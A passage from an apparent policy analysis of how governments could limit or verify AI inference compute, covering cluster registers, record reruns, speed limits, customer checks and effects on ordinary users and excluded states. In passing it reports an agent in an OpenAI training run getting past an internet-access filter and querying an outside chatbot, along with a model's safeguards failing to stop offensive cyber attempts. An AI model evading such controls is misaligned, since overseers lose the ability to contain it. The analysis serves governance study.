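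Scher and colleagues exempted inference from their controls because, in August 2025, they thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence through inference alone. They write that governments would need to control inference as well as training, with more invasive measures, if running a model could cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI development. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development under human supervision. By their reasoning, this strengthens the case for controlling inference.

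One article restricts what people may use inference for. It prohibits or controls research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, including work on better inference methods. The ban would presumably apply whether people or agents did the research, but the methods for checking compliance are designed for human researchers. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. These methods work because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They would reveal less about a company whose agents do most of the research.

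The draft is also less clear about generated training data than the European Commission's guidelines are. The draft's definition of a training run covers any computation that optimises a model's weights, including games that a model plays against itself during training. It doesn't expressly cover a dataset that an existing model generates beforehand. Inspectors would partly close this gap above 10²² FLOP, because they would see the data and could reject any method of generating it that was not on the approved list.

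The register would not cover clusters of up to 16 H100s. Two eight-chip servers running a 70-billion-parameter model could generate about 250 million tokens a day in conversations of 100,000 tokens, based on the ideal figures in the previous section. That is enough for 25 tasks of 10 million tokens each, although real systems would manage fewer. Like the US limit on rented chips, this threshold would restrict a mass service much more than a few intensive tasks.

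A lower limit on cluster size would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate clusters of 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. This difficulty also limits how far a treaty could lower its training threshold to compensate for inference. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes a secret run at that scale impractical. The same chips would need only 73 days to perform 10²³ FLOP. To keep the time at two years, the treaty would have to lower the cluster limit to one or two chips.

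### Checking that a cluster only runs models

A register shows where the chips are. Inspectors could find out what the chips are doing by limiting the connections between them or repeating some of their computations.

Connection limits rely on training moving much more data between machines than inference does. When several servers train one model together, they must repeatedly combine the changes that each has calculated for every weight. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per value, that is 140 gigabytes each time. A line carrying 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which MIRI's draft treats separate machines as one cluster, would take 45 seconds to move it, and a line carrying one gigabit per second would take 19 minutes. A server that writes 14,600 tokens per second sends out only about half a megabit of text per second, which either line could easily carry.

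The operator has to accept the slower connections, and inspectors have to make sure nobody replaces them. The limit would catch conventional large training runs but, for the reasons given earlier, would be much less effective against reinforcement learning. Training methods that need less communication also narrow the difference between training and inference, which is one reason MIRI's draft would restrict research on them. The limit would also hinder legitimate operators, because the largest models don't fit on one server and need fast connections between servers even to answer a question.

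The second method checks the operator's own records. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could require operators to declare the work their chips do, and could then rerun some of it. For inference, an operator would record each request, the model that answered it, the settings and the output. An inspector would choose some records at random, run the same model on trusted chips and compare the results, allowing for small differences in how chips round numbers. The formula for repeated attempts also gives the chance of finding at least one false record. Checking 300 records gives a 95% chance if 1% are false, and checking 3,000 gives the same chance if 0.1% are false. Either sample is a tiny fraction of a large service's traffic, so rerunning it would take negligible extra compute.

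A correct record proves only that the chips did the declared work. To check that they did nothing else, inspectors have to compare the declared operations with the chips' electricity use and total capacity. Small errors matter in a large facility. If inspectors can't account for 5% of the time on 10,000 H100s, the gap is equivalent to 500 chips. At 40% of full speed on 16-bit numbers, 500 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months. Inspectors would therefore need very accurate accounts, or less accurate ones combined with limits on connections.

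Rerunning requests also exposes what users wrote. The technical alternatives are not ready for this purpose. Some chips can certify which software they are running without revealing the data. Ansari reports that cloud companies sell this for general computing, but that none of the four providers surveyed (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) offers it for requests to its AI models. Cryptographers can also prove that a particular model produced an output without disclosing the model or the request, but for frontier models the proofs take far too much computation to be practical.

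Scher and colleagues expect that chips with built-in monitoring could eventually replace on-site inspectors, and think the most relevant estimate is two to five more years of development. Even if this monitoring worked perfectly, it would show only that a cluster was running models. They think detecting the creation of a new model is much easier than confirming that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, and they aren't sure how hard the latter would be.

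### Limits on speed and on tool use

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further than MIRI's draft and proposes limiting a system's computing speed as well as the compute used to train it. A speed limit would apply to inference directly. Unlike a limit on training, it addresses the danger that a system might work too fast, or on too many things at once, for people to supervise it.

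The effect of a limit on computing speed depends on where it is set. The revoked US executive order required companies to report clusters at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A 100-billion-parameter model uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a system limited to that speed could in theory generate 500 million tokens per second, enough for 10 million agents generating 50 tokens per second each. On the same assumptions, the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform would need only about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Real systems are much less efficient, but a limit meant to restrict automated research would still have to be far below 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

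No practical speed limit would prevent a single demanding task, since even a 10-million-token answer from a small model takes less compute than one A100 can deliver in two hours. Total compute is speed multiplied by time, so anyone who can wait can get the same total from a slower system. Speed limits therefore restrict large teams of agents and urgent work more than work on a few problems that can wait.

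A speed limit also needs a definition of "a system". If it includes every copy of a model that a company runs, a popular chatbot could exceed the limit by having many users. If it includes only copies that work together, the regulator has to know which ones share their results. The operator would have to provide that information, because from outside, a thousand cooperating agents look much like a thousand copies serving separate customers.

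Developers can also restrict inference by what the model is doing rather than by how much compute it uses. OpenAI did this in September 2026, after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and the Press Trust of India reported that the company would also pause all other training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models, and that it defined tool use broadly. The reported pause therefore covered inference, although much of the press called it a pause in training. Pausing only training would have left part of the danger in place, because an agent connected to tools can cause harm even when nobody is updating its weights.

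OpenAI could act quickly and without anyone else's cooperation because it held the weights and ran the servers. A restriction on tool use also leaves a model able to answer questions, which is most of what many customers want. But the pause was voluntary and applied to one company, which would itself decide when its safeguards were good enough to resume training. A law that required similar pauses would need a definition of tool use and a way for outsiders to confirm that a company had stopped.

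### Identifying large customers

Cloud companies and model providers could also identify their large customers. Ansari cites Egan and Heim, who proposed that the US government require companies renting out compute for advanced AI to verify who their customers are, as banks must under anti-money-laundering laws. The November 2026 export rule already depends on such checks, because exporters have to find out whom a data centre serves.

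A cloud company sees how many chips a customer rents, and a model provider sees the requests and answers, but neither sees what an operator runs on its own chips with its own copy of the weights.

Providers already have much of what they would need to apply controls to inference. All four providers in Ansari's survey link requests to accounts, though they check identities less thoroughly than a bank would. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, though some customers can arrange for it not to keep their content. Providers also limit how fast customers can use their models. Anthropic's limits range from 30,000 input tokens per minute for new customers to as many as 10 million for large ones. A regulator could require identity checks for the higher limits without making companies build much that is new.

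However, volume is a poor guide to how much compute goes into each task. Suppose a rule requires extra checks on customers who use a billion tokens a month. A shop that answers a million customer questions with 1,000 tokens each reaches that total. A customer who runs 20 tasks of 50 million tokens each also reaches it, but one who runs 19 such tasks does not. A rule based on tokens per task would be better at finding intensive use, but the provider would have to work out which requests belong to the same task.

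Customers who rent chips for training are easier to identify than inference customers, because there are few of them and each run lasts for weeks. Inference consists of enormous numbers of short requests, many sent by other software. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to the surveillance of communications, and notes that it is unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's would allow monitoring detailed enough to be useful. Identity checks on the largest accounts are less intrusive, since the provider only has to know who the customers are and their total usage.

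These checks would deter ordinary misuse and give investigators a record to follow. Their effectiveness depends on how well the provider can confirm identities, and Anthropic's accusation that Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests that this ability is limited. Customers can also avoid the checks if a comparable model is free to download.

### Control of the weights

A control on weights works for inference of any size, including the small number of intensive tasks that limits on clusters and speed would miss. It requires developers to protect the weights from theft and not publish them. Governments have to decide which models to control, and could use training compute, test results or both to do so. The control works best for a new model that only its developer holds.

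Controls on inference can't undo the earlier publication of model weights. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of which would have published weights by the time an agreement took effect. They conclude that it isn't feasible to prevent people from using those models, but that it is feasible to prevent large modifications, which is the purpose of their separate 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training.

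The limit of 10²³ FLOP still allows substantial changes. It is enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 170 billion tokens. By the earlier estimate, distillation on the scale of the 151 million exchanges with Claude would be just within the limit. It would still require approval, because it would far exceed the 10²² FLOP threshold, and inspectors would see where the data came from.

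Published weights also weaken several other controls. Caparelli Piochi's budget declaration works where a provider runs the model. For open models, he would replace it with a statement in the model's documentation, which can inform users but not restrict them. Ansari points out that a model on a private computer has no shared system through which anyone could monitor it. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A provider's separate filters and account limits would still apply after that retraining, but only to people who use the model through the provider.

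### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari's survey rates the technical readiness of 20 measures, including many of these. Six monitor inference, for example by counting the tokens in each request, seven verify records, and seven enforce limits. Providers already sell the basic technology for 15 of the 20. Two more could be ready in two or three years, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one, measuring the energy used by each request, is speculative. The survey counts a measure as ready if a commercial product exists, whether or not a regulator could rely on it against someone determined to break the rules.

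Ansari therefore also rated each mechanism against different adversaries. The table shows how many of the 20 mechanisms Ansari considers adequate against a user, who sends requests to a model, and against a deployer, the organisation that runs it.

| Adversary's capability | Against a user | Against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

Most of the mechanisms depend on the deployer keeping honest records and leaving the filters on. A capable state running models on its own hardware can bypass the platforms that have those records and filters, so Ansari rates 17 mechanisms inadequate against it. The other three offer partial protection: hardware that certifies what it is running, cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool calls, and rate limits.

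Even the partial rating for rate limits seems generous. Ansari gives it because a deployer still has to go through a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a government that runs a model only for its own agencies doesn't need that scale. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness of seven mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two, but Ansari doesn't report a similar check for the ratings against adversaries. The main finding doesn't depend on fine distinctions, though, because a platform's controls can't bind someone who doesn't use the platform.

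The results are more encouraging for domestic regulation, because a government that wants to stop ordinary misuse of commercial models has many usable tools. Countries that host little training may be able to enforce only rules on deployment. Against a state that runs its own models, the remaining options are to deny it chips and weights or to get its consent to inspections. MIRI's draft relies on its members' consent. If a country refuses and appears to be developing superintelligence, the draft provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware. A member could normally run an existing model in a declared facility, however much inference compute it used on each task, unless the work was restricted research.

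## Whether limits on inference can spare ordinary uses

Most of the measures in the previous section supervise inference without limiting it. Premise 5 is that governments can't limit inference without burdening ordinary use, because the same chips serve both the millions of people who ask short questions and the few who use millions of tokens on one problem.

### What 760 chips can do in a day

The US export rule of November 2026 sets its limit for Chinese customers of overseas data centres at about 760 H100s. If each chip processes 1,000 tokens per second, the cluster's daily capacity is:

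760 × 1,000 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 66 billion tokens

Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions and gives it a document to summarise might use 20,000 tokens a day. The cluster could serve about 3.3 million such people. It could instead complete about 660 runs a day of 100 million tokens each, the largest budget in AISI's tests of Mythos Preview. Each run uses as many tokens as 5,000 of these people do in a day. The operator can divide the cluster between chatbot users and long runs in any proportion.

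The figure of 1,000 is an assumption, but a measurement from May 2026 comes close to it. NVIDIA lists a result in which each H200 chip processed 1,053 tokens per second running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer, so the model wrote only about a ninth of the tokens it processed and read the rest. At that ratio, a light user's 20,000 tokens would include about 1,700 words of answers.

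The answers arrived at about 8 tokens per second. That is faster than most people read, but at that speed a reasoning model would need about 20 minutes to write 10,000 tokens of intermediate steps. An operator can give each user faster answers by running fewer conversations at once, but this lowers the chip's total output. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, by the chip-industry research company SemiAnalysis, reports that each H100 processed up to 1,376 tokens per second, but only 116 when every conversation had to receive 30 tokens per second, and 26 when every conversation had to receive 100.

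The next table applies several measurements to a cluster of 760 chips. The other figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* and *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100*. All the measured rates count both tokens read and tokens written.

| Model and chip | Tokens per second in each conversation | Tokens per second per chip | Light users served per day | Runs of 100 million tokens per day |
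|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed figure | – | 1,000 | 3.3 million | 657 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, H200 | 8 | 1,053 | 3.5 million | 691 |
| DeepSeek R1, H200 | 50 | 982 | 3.2 million | 645 |
| DeepSeek R1, H100 | 50 | 74 | 240,000 | 49 |
| gpt-oss-120b, H100 | 50 | 8,973 | 29 million | 5,892 |

Two clusters of the same size under the US rule can therefore differ greatly in capacity. DeepSeek R1's throughput is 13 times as high on the H200 as on the H100 at the same speed per user, although the two chips have the same TPP. Memory probably explains much of the gap. At one byte per parameter, R1's weights take up about 670 gigabytes, slightly more than a server with eight H100s can hold and much less than one with eight H200s can. Software improvements may also explain some of the gap, since the H200 tests continued for three months after the H100 tests ended.

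Better software can increase the number of tokens that the same chips generate. The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a new way of dividing a DeepSeek model among 96 H100s that let them generate up to five times as many tokens. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* reports that engineers raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's output on an AMD chip from 20 to 2,256 tokens per second in 26 days, an unusually large gain because the first version barely worked. Still, a regulator who limits the number of chips can't know for long how many tokens that limit allows.

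A chip can process more tokens when running agents because they reread the same text at each step, and the software can reuse most of the values it stored earlier. In SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B*, which used replays of real coding sessions with a 397-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, each H100 processed 6,053 tokens per second, including those whose stored values were reused. At that rate, 760 chips could complete about 4,000 runs a day, each of 100 million tokens.

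Long runs also take time, no matter how many chips the operator has. If the model writes a ninth of the 100 million tokens in a single sequence, the run takes about two and a half days at 50 tokens per second and more than two weeks at 8. An operator who needs a faster result has to accept less total output or divide the task among parallel agents.

### Fewer copies when each one thinks longer

Once a developer finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the number at "millions" for a frontier model. Ord points out that this assumes each copy needs little compute. If a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach the same capability, the developer can deploy it on only 1% as many tasks. He adds that the first systems to match human workers might for a time cost more than those workers.

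A state short of chips has to make the same trade. With 760 H200s running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it could serve 3.5 million people at 20,000 tokens each a day, or 35,000 people at 2 million tokens each. It could not give a whole population agents that work for hours. But if it took 1% of the cluster from its light users, it could do about seven runs of 100 million tokens a day, and 35,000 people would lose service.

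Some dangerous projects need very few runs. In 2025, attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The number of tokens used isn't public, but even at 100 million per target, the whole campaign would have used about an hour of the cluster's capacity.

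A shortage of inference compute does more to restrict projects that need many copies of a model running for a long time, such as automated research or attacks on thousands of targets at once. Ord also thinks that heavy inference makes stolen weights less valuable to a thief who wants to sell a service, because the thief still has to pay for the inference. But for someone who wants high performance on a few tasks, he thinks inference scaling increases the number of models worth stealing.

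### Telling light use from intensive use

A limit on cluster size can't separate ordinary use from intensive runs, because a mass service needs far more chips than a few intensive runs do. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by June 2026, according to an official estimate reported by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Serving each of them 20,000 tokens a day with DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 154,000 H200s, while a hundred runs a day of 100 million tokens each would take 110. A government that allowed a cluster large enough for the mass service would also allow enough capacity for 140,000 such runs a day.

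Cluster size restricts which models an operator can run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights take up 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. An operator could keep some of the weights in slower memory, but the model would run very slowly. K3 is worth keeping out of small clusters because it completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. Woodward and Rogoyski take that result from a joint British and American assessment, in which the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. Smaller models would still fit, and a size limit would become less useful as they improved.

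A cluster limit does not affect the smallest ordinary uses. Ansari notes that developers can compress capable models enough to run on consumer hardware, so someone who wants help with an email may need only a laptop. This does not help a company whose work needs a larger model.

A limit on tokens per task looks more promising, because 100 million tokens is 5,000 times a light user's daily total. A cap of one million per task would leave translation, customer service and most office work unaffected. It would not affect clinical questions either, since models stopped improving on those within 16,000 tokens in McFadyen and colleagues' tests. But it would hinder software engineers, since evaluators normally allow 16 million tokens for a single task on SWE-Bench Pro.

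A cap high enough for those engineers comes close to allowing attacks. No model that AISI tested completed its simulated attack on a corporate network with fewer than 30 million tokens. A cap of 20 million would fall between a normal software task and that attack, but the two token budgets differ by less than a factor of two. Better models may complete the attack with fewer tokens, and an attacker who needs only part of it can already use fewer. As more businesses use agents for long tasks, there will probably be less room for such a cap.

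Users could also avoid a cap by dividing their work. Each time the software summarises an agent's record, a user could stop the run and give the summary to a new agent, which the provider might count as a new task. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs found a correct answer to more questions than one long run with the same total budget, so a cap on each run might not worsen such a user's results. A provider could try to link related runs, but this would not work for operators that have their own chips and weights, because they do not use a provider.

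Tokens are also an uneven measure of compute. At 50 tokens per second for each conversation, an H100 processes 121 times as many tokens with gpt-oss-120b as with DeepSeek R1. Token counts also greatly overstate the new computation done by agents that reuse nearly all of their earlier text. A limit in FLOP per task would be fairer across models and workloads, but it would depend even more on the operator's own records.

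Governments could instead exempt particular types of use, as BIS did for recommender systems. ChinaTalk quotes the analyst Chris McGuire warning that a broad interpretation of that exemption could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". Tutoring and office work would be even harder to exempt, because people use the same general model for them as for finding a flaw in someone else's software. Exemptions could cover narrow systems such as speech recognition, but not most of what those 700 million people do with chatbots.

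Ord suggests a rule based on the model instead of the use. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and models above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, that have been post-trained for high-inference deployment. This would spare older and simpler models that can't use a large inference budget well. Ord thinks it would complicate the rules and make the threshold less clear. The rule would also spare fewer ordinary users each year, as more everyday products run on reasoning models.

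### Who goes short when chips are scarce

China's experience in 2025 suggests that a chip shortage can affect ordinary service before it affects frontier training. After the United States stopped sales of the H20 in April, Mint reported slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections at Chinese developers. Moonshot acknowledged that its Kimi K2 model was very slow a few days after launch, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble. Meanwhile, the best-funded Chinese developers kept starting training runs comparable in scale to those of Western companies. Mint concluded that chips for inference had become the bottleneck for the industry's growth.

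New models attract sudden surges of users in any country, so a chip shortage may not explain all of Moonshot's trouble. Alibaba was less affected. It had a large cloud business, and its new reasoning model was about a quarter of the size of Kimi K2. DeepSeek and Moonshot had also published their models' weights, which let companies abroad serve the models on chips that the Chinese developers couldn't buy. That helped customers who could use a foreign service, but a business with confidential data might not be able to.

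After the rule of November 2026, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, quoted the technology analyst Zhang Yi as expecting "relatively acute pressure" on training and data centre construction. But Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, said the impact on firms that build applications had been minimal, because few of them train their own models and those that do don't need the most powerful chips.

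Jia spoke about a week after the rule took effect, when existing data centres still had most of their 90 days to obtain licences. A lasting shortage could later mean higher prices or slower service for application firms, which buy inference from others. Some companies may be affected directly. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times that companies planning to use H200s for inference would have to revise their plans. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, had earlier told the same newspaper that Chinese chips from Huawei and Cambricon could already handle many inference tasks.

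ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that China could keep light use going even if it lost its rented chips. ChinaTalk estimates the rented supply at about 1.2 million H100s, or a third of the computing power that China could use for the most advanced models. The other two thirds would equal about 2.4 million H100s, roughly 15 times the 154,000 H200s in the earlier calculation. The comparison is rough, because ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, the mix of chips differs, and the same chips also have to train models and run agents. But it suggests that a shortage of basic chatbot service in China would result partly from how companies and officials divided the chips they had.

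Prices may be a better guide to the burden on ordinary users than outages. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of running DeepSeek R1 at 50 tokens per second at $4.38 per million tokens on the H100 and $0.34 on the H200. A light user's annual cost would be about $32 on the H100 and $2.50 on the H200. For 700 million people, that is $22 billion a year compared with $1.7 billion. A run of 100 million tokens would cost $438 instead of $34, a negligible difference for an intelligence agency. Denying a country better inference chips can therefore greatly raise costs for its public with almost no effect on the most determined users.

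China's experience is also an uncertain guide because China has its own substitute chips. If application firms avoid harm because they can switch to Huawei's chips, an operator who wants to do intensive runs can switch too. In a country without its own chip makers, neither could switch, and ordinary users would be more exposed to harm.

### What excluded states are asked to accept

A government that denies other states only frontier training can claim to leave them the economic benefits of AI. That claim is weaker if the government also limits inference, because inference delivers most of those benefits. Officials in the excluded states could then reasonably think the aim is to hold back their economies.

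Woodward and Rogoyski, who work in Britain, strengthen this argument. They class every state except the United States and China as dependent to some degree on foreign frontier models. The cost of training at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and those two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. Most countries therefore can't train frontier models, regardless of the rules. They can realistically control how they run models, where they deploy them and what happens to their data, which Woodward and Rogoyski call sovereignty at the level of inference. A limit on inference would take away the form of independence these states can achieve.

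The claim is weaker for states that already object to controls on training. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes security through scarcity as "enforced technological underdevelopment" for poorer countries. It argues that compute thresholds hinder local innovation and make these countries depend on software and infrastructure from richer ones. It also argues that the controls are badly aimed, because people in those countries face more immediate harm from imported systems for policing and surveillance. On this view, being allowed to run someone else's model provides only a small part of the benefits of AI.

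Americans disagree about how much access other countries should have to advanced AI chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating the chips much as governments treat enriched uranium, which means controlling them whatever their owners plan to run. This comparison leaves out how many people rely on the chips every day. The Trump administration prefers to sell chips and keep the buyers dependent, which leaves excluded states more of the benefits, but only as customers of a rival.

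China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed the November 2026 rule, which it said interfered with normal trade and disrupted the semiconductor supply chain. The same objection would apply to a rule that restricted only training, so sparing inference might not win Beijing's acceptance, though it could still matter to China's economic plans. The telecoms expert Xiang Ligang told Global Times that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last for some time, but that China could match or surpass the United States in making practical AI affordable. An effective limit on inference would interfere with that strategy much more than a limit on frontier training would.

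Legitimacy has practical value even for a country as powerful as the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the export controls rely on cooperation from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. A treaty with inspections would need consent from many more governments. They might accept a limit on inference more readily if it also bound the states that proposed it, because those states would otherwise invite accusations of protecting a commercial lead.

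### High limits, quotas and supervised access

One reply to the legitimacy argument is to limit only very large clusters. If the limit applied to each site, a national chatbot could run in a dozen smaller data centres at some extra cost, and most users would notice little difference. But clusters for intensive runs would be far below the limit. In NVIDIA's test, eight H200s handled 128 conversations at once. At that load, even 30,000 agents, the number on Anthropic's main internal platform, would need only about 1,900 H200s. Real agents have longer records and may need faster answers, but even several times as many chips could still be few compared with a national service.

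Another reply is to guarantee each country an exempt quota of inference capacity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a related bargain, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and kept the right to civilian nuclear energy. Countries that made and kept a verifiable commitment to safe and secure chip practices could buy large numbers of the most advanced chips. Unlike a plain export ban, this would give countries a clear benefit in return for accepting checks.

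Those checks would have to cover how the chips are used as well as where they are, because a quota alone cannot provide enough for ordinary users without also allowing intensive use. A country of 10 million people would need about 2,200 H200s to give everyone 20,000 tokens a day with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The same chips could instead handle 2,000 runs of 100 million tokens each per day. A quota small enough to prevent this would be too small for the population.

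Hardware might eventually make such conditions easier to enforce. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses mechanisms built into AI systems' hardware that could enforce rules on how owners use their chips. The US government has restricted exports to several countries mainly because it fears that Chinese companies will get access to the chips there. Many users in those countries would welcome a way to prove that they were complying with their licences. If both sides trusted the mechanism, these users could own the chips and run models locally. However, a limit on inference would require proof that none of a chip's work is dangerous, which is harder to provide than proof of which companies use it.

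Supervised access to models on someone else's servers can separate light from intensive use better than the other responses can. The provider can see how many tokens an account uses, ask a customer what a very large task is for, and leave everyone else alone. An excluded state could get ample capacity for its schools and hospitals without holding the weights or the chips.

But the state would have to trust the supplier's government. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. Governments on worse terms with the United States have even less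 reason to rely on such access.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models as a fallback and pool resources with their neighbours. A regional data centre under shared control could be a workable compromise, because each member could watch the others' use and no foreign supplier could switch it off. The open-weight fallback is a security risk, because a state that can run a model such as K3 independently for cyber defence can also use it for attack. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations in the joint British and American assessment. Governments that want to prevent intensive cyber runs would therefore have to restrict the same fallback that makes supervised access acceptable.
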